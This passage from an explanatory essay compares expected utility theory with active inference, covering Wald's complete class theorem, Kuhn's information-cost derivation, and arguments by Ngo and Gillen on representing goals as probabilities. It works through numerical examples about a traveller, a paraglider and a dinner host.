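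Researchers in active inference often cite the *complete class theorem*, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s. A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some state. When the number of states is finite, Wald's theorem implies that every admissible rule maximises expected utility for some prior over the states.

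The traveller's display board, which shows a warning on 90% of days with a signal fault and 40% of days without one, provides an example. These are some rules she could follow:

| Rule | On time, no fault | On time, fault | Best if the probability of a fault is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the tram | 100% | 50% | below 64% |
| Take the bus only after a warning | 84% | 59% | 64% to 96% |
| Always take the bus | 60% | 60% | above 96% |
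| Take the bus only without a warning | 76% | 51% | never best |
| Toss a coin between tram and bus | 80% | 55% | never best |

The last two rules are inadmissible because taking the bus only after a warning does better whether or not there is a fault. So the theorem leaves out some kinds of behaviour, including some random choices.

For the admissible rules, though, an observer can learn little about the traveller from the fit. Suppose she takes the bus only after a warning. One observer could conclude that she thinks faults happen on 80% of days. Another could conclude that she correctly believes, before looking at the board, that they happen on 10% of days, but that being on time matters 36 times as much to her when there is a fault. Her behaviour depends only on the product of probability and utility, and both accounts give days with a fault four times the total weight of days without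 one, so they predict the same choices.

An observer who can also choose the utility function freely can fit any behaviour. For example, if every outcome has the same utility for the traveller, any choice is optimal, even one made by tossing a coin. So reproducing what an agent did with some prior and some preferences isn't much of an achievement for either theory. A more demanding test would be to estimate the preferences from one set of choices and use them to predict another.

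### From expected utility to active inference

Kuhn attempts a more substantial connection, in which expected utility turns into active inference when the agent has limited capacity for deliberation. For each action, the agent can replace its predicted probabilities P(s | a) with others, Q(s | a), at the kind of information cost that Ortega and Braun used. It maximises

Σ Q(s | a) U(s) − (1/β) D(Q(s | a) ‖ P(s | a)), summing over states s.

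The solution is

P*(s | a) = P(s | a) exp(β U(s)) / Z(a),

where Z(a) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Kuhn then treats P* as the agent's preferred distribution and assumes that it doesn't depend on the action. Substituting it back into the objective leaves an agent that picks the action whose predicted states diverge least from P*(s). In a fully observed problem, this is the active inference objective.

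The result depends mostly on the assumption about the action. With β at 1 and height as utility, the formula gives a separate distribution for each mountain, with an 80% chance that the paraglider reaches the summit on the first and a 75% chance on the second. Kuhn's comparison instead uses a single preferred distribution, which assigns 33% to the first summit, 55% to the second summit and 12% to the chasm. Kuhn also treats Z as a constant, but it is 2.03 for the first mountain and 2.39 for the second.

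If she keeps the dependence on the action, the best score for each mountain is ln Z(a), which is 0.71 for the first and 0.87 for the second, so she climbs the second. The same risk-seeking calculation led the photographer to enter the competition. If she can't change the probabilities, Q equals P, the information cost is zero and she maximises expected utility. She is indifferent in that case, because both mountains have the same expected height. An active inference agent is indifferent too, because its entropy bonus is the same for both climbs. That bonus enters Kuhn's derivation only when he replaces the separate distributions with one, and it would affect a choice between climbs that differ in entropy.

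Kuhn concludes that the two agents behave alike in fully observed problems only if the utility function is the active inference agent's reward multiplied by a positive number, possibly plus a constant. Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee that they behave alike unless β changes to compensate, since multiplying the diner's utilities by 7 changed her order from the surprise to the soup.

Kuhn finds that in partially observed problems, his agent's objective equals G minus the ambiguity, which leaves only the risk. Leaving out the ambiguity can change which option the agent chooses. Suppose one tram is late at random 10% of the time, and another is late 12% of the time, always because of a signal fault. Their risks are 0.02 and 0.04, so Kuhn's agent takes the first, as would an expected-utility agent. An active inference agent takes the second, because the first has an ambiguity of 0.33 and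 the second has none.

Kuhn accepts that active inference can subsume expected utility when utility equals the reward. He rejects the claim that it always can, because economists also use curved utility functions, which represent attitudes to risk. He concedes that expected utility can't match active inference in explaining from first principles why agents exist and act.

### Same choices, same objective, same algorithm

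Agents with different objectives can make the same choices. The traveller takes the tram over the bus whether she maximises expected utility or minimises G, but the two objectives differ on the train that is never late. Matching choices on a limited set of problems, or with a prior chosen afterwards, do not show that the objectives are the same.

Agents can also have the same objective but different algorithms. An agent that maximises expected log preference is maximising expected utility with ln p*(o) as the utility, whatever algorithm it uses, such as searching through plans or passing messages between parts of a model. These algorithms agree when their calculations are exact, but they can make different mistakes when they approximate, as the mean-field agents did in the corridor. Gershman's second kind of distinctive prediction depends on such differences.

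The phrase "minimising prediction error" can hide this distinction because it describes two very different algorithms. In the first, the agent turns its preferences into optimistic beliefs, infers how it will act and then acts that way. The traveller expects to be on time, infers that she will take the tram and takes it. This gives the same result as forming accurate beliefs and then choosing the best action, so the optimistic beliefs are an implementation detail.

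In the other algorithm, the agent plans its actions so that its future observations will be easy to predict. It might study a timetable or lock itself in a dark room where nothing happens. Fixed preferences can keep it out of the dark room, because an animal that expects to be fed would find starvation surprising. But this is a different and more complicated kind of planning, and evidence that the brain uses optimistic beliefs to control movement isn't evidence that it plans this way.

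### Representing beliefs and goals together

Ngo's argument is interesting partly because active inference might offer a useful way to represent goals, even if it doesn't contain expected utility.

Suppose a host has a model of a good dinner party in which the numbers of plates, chairs and portions all match the number of guests. She usually invites six people, but this time eight are coming. She sets the number of guests to eight and infers that she wants eight plates, chairs and portions. She can use the same procedure to predict an ordinary dinner and to work out the details of a good one, and she never has to list and score every possible party.

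Critics object that this only rearranges the terms. A utility function can also depend on whether plates match guests. Cooper's 1988 method already let a planner use inference algorithms by adding a success variable. The host also has to assign probabilities in her model to things she doesn't care about, such as the colour of the plates. Under expected free energy, those probabilities can affect her choices, as the colour of the soup bowl affected the diner's.

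Gillen's reply to Ngo is plausible for the same reason. As the host's model becomes more detailed, it has to distinguish the features she wants from those that are merely common at dinner parties. It then contains much the same information as a set of beliefs and a utility function.

An agent that learns has to use experience to update its forecasts but not its preferences, even if it stores both as probabilities. Suppose the traveller stores her preference for being on time as if she had seen 95 punctual trips and 5 late ones. She then takes the bus 100 times and is late on 40 of them. If she updates the stored preference as she would an ordinary belief, the probability it gives to being on time falls from 95% to 155/200, or 77.5%. Her preference for being on time has then weakened because she was often late.
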